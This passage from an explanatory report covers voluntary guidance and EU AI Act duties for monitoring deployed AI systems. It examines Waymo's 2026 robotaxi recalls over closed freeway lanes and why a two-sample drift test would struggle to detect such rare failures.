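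The agencies also want operators to include AI failures in their incident response plans, with instructions for bypassing the AI system. They want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that a system can give improper advice. Everything in the document is voluntary, including sharing information about incidents with the authorities.

Binding duties come from other rules. US nuclear plants, for example, need a licence amendment to replace manual sensor calibration checks with online monitoring. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular drift test, and these duties take effect later than some other parts of the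 law.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Recalls can create a public record of how a deployed system failed. In June 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. The company and federal filings described at least 13 cases of vehicles driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs announcing a ramp closure. Waymo paused its freeway service and turned to a software update, according to Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026).

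The filings made the number of cases public, but people on the road had noticed at least one. CBS News also reported a Bay Area couple's account of a Waymo that sped through a construction zone with police following. Passengers and police can recognise this kind of failure immediately, unlike an error in a flow estimate, which nobody can see. Such accounts don't show whether Waymo's own monitoring had already found the problem.

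California's Department of Motor Vehicles later barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department did so because three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was controlling traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had led to no reported collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy. This was the second recall over closed lanes, which suggests that the earlier update had not covered every case.

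A closed ramp, like a disconnected power line, temporarily changes which routes are available. But road works were common long before these cars were deployed, so the failures may reflect a gap in the original software rather than drift. The 13 cases are also not enough to calculate a failure rate, which would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

The incident reports also can't show what a drift monitor would have done. Closures would probably have been hard to detect with a two-sample test, because they make up so little of ordinary driving. If one reading in 10,000 came from a closed lane, the gap that a KS test measures could be at most 0.0001, and each window would need about 370 million independent readings before the test's 5% threshold fell that low. Checking each camera image separately or using a live list of road closures might work better. To find out,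 someone would have to replay the cars' records through each monitor, including enough ordinary trips to count the false alarms.
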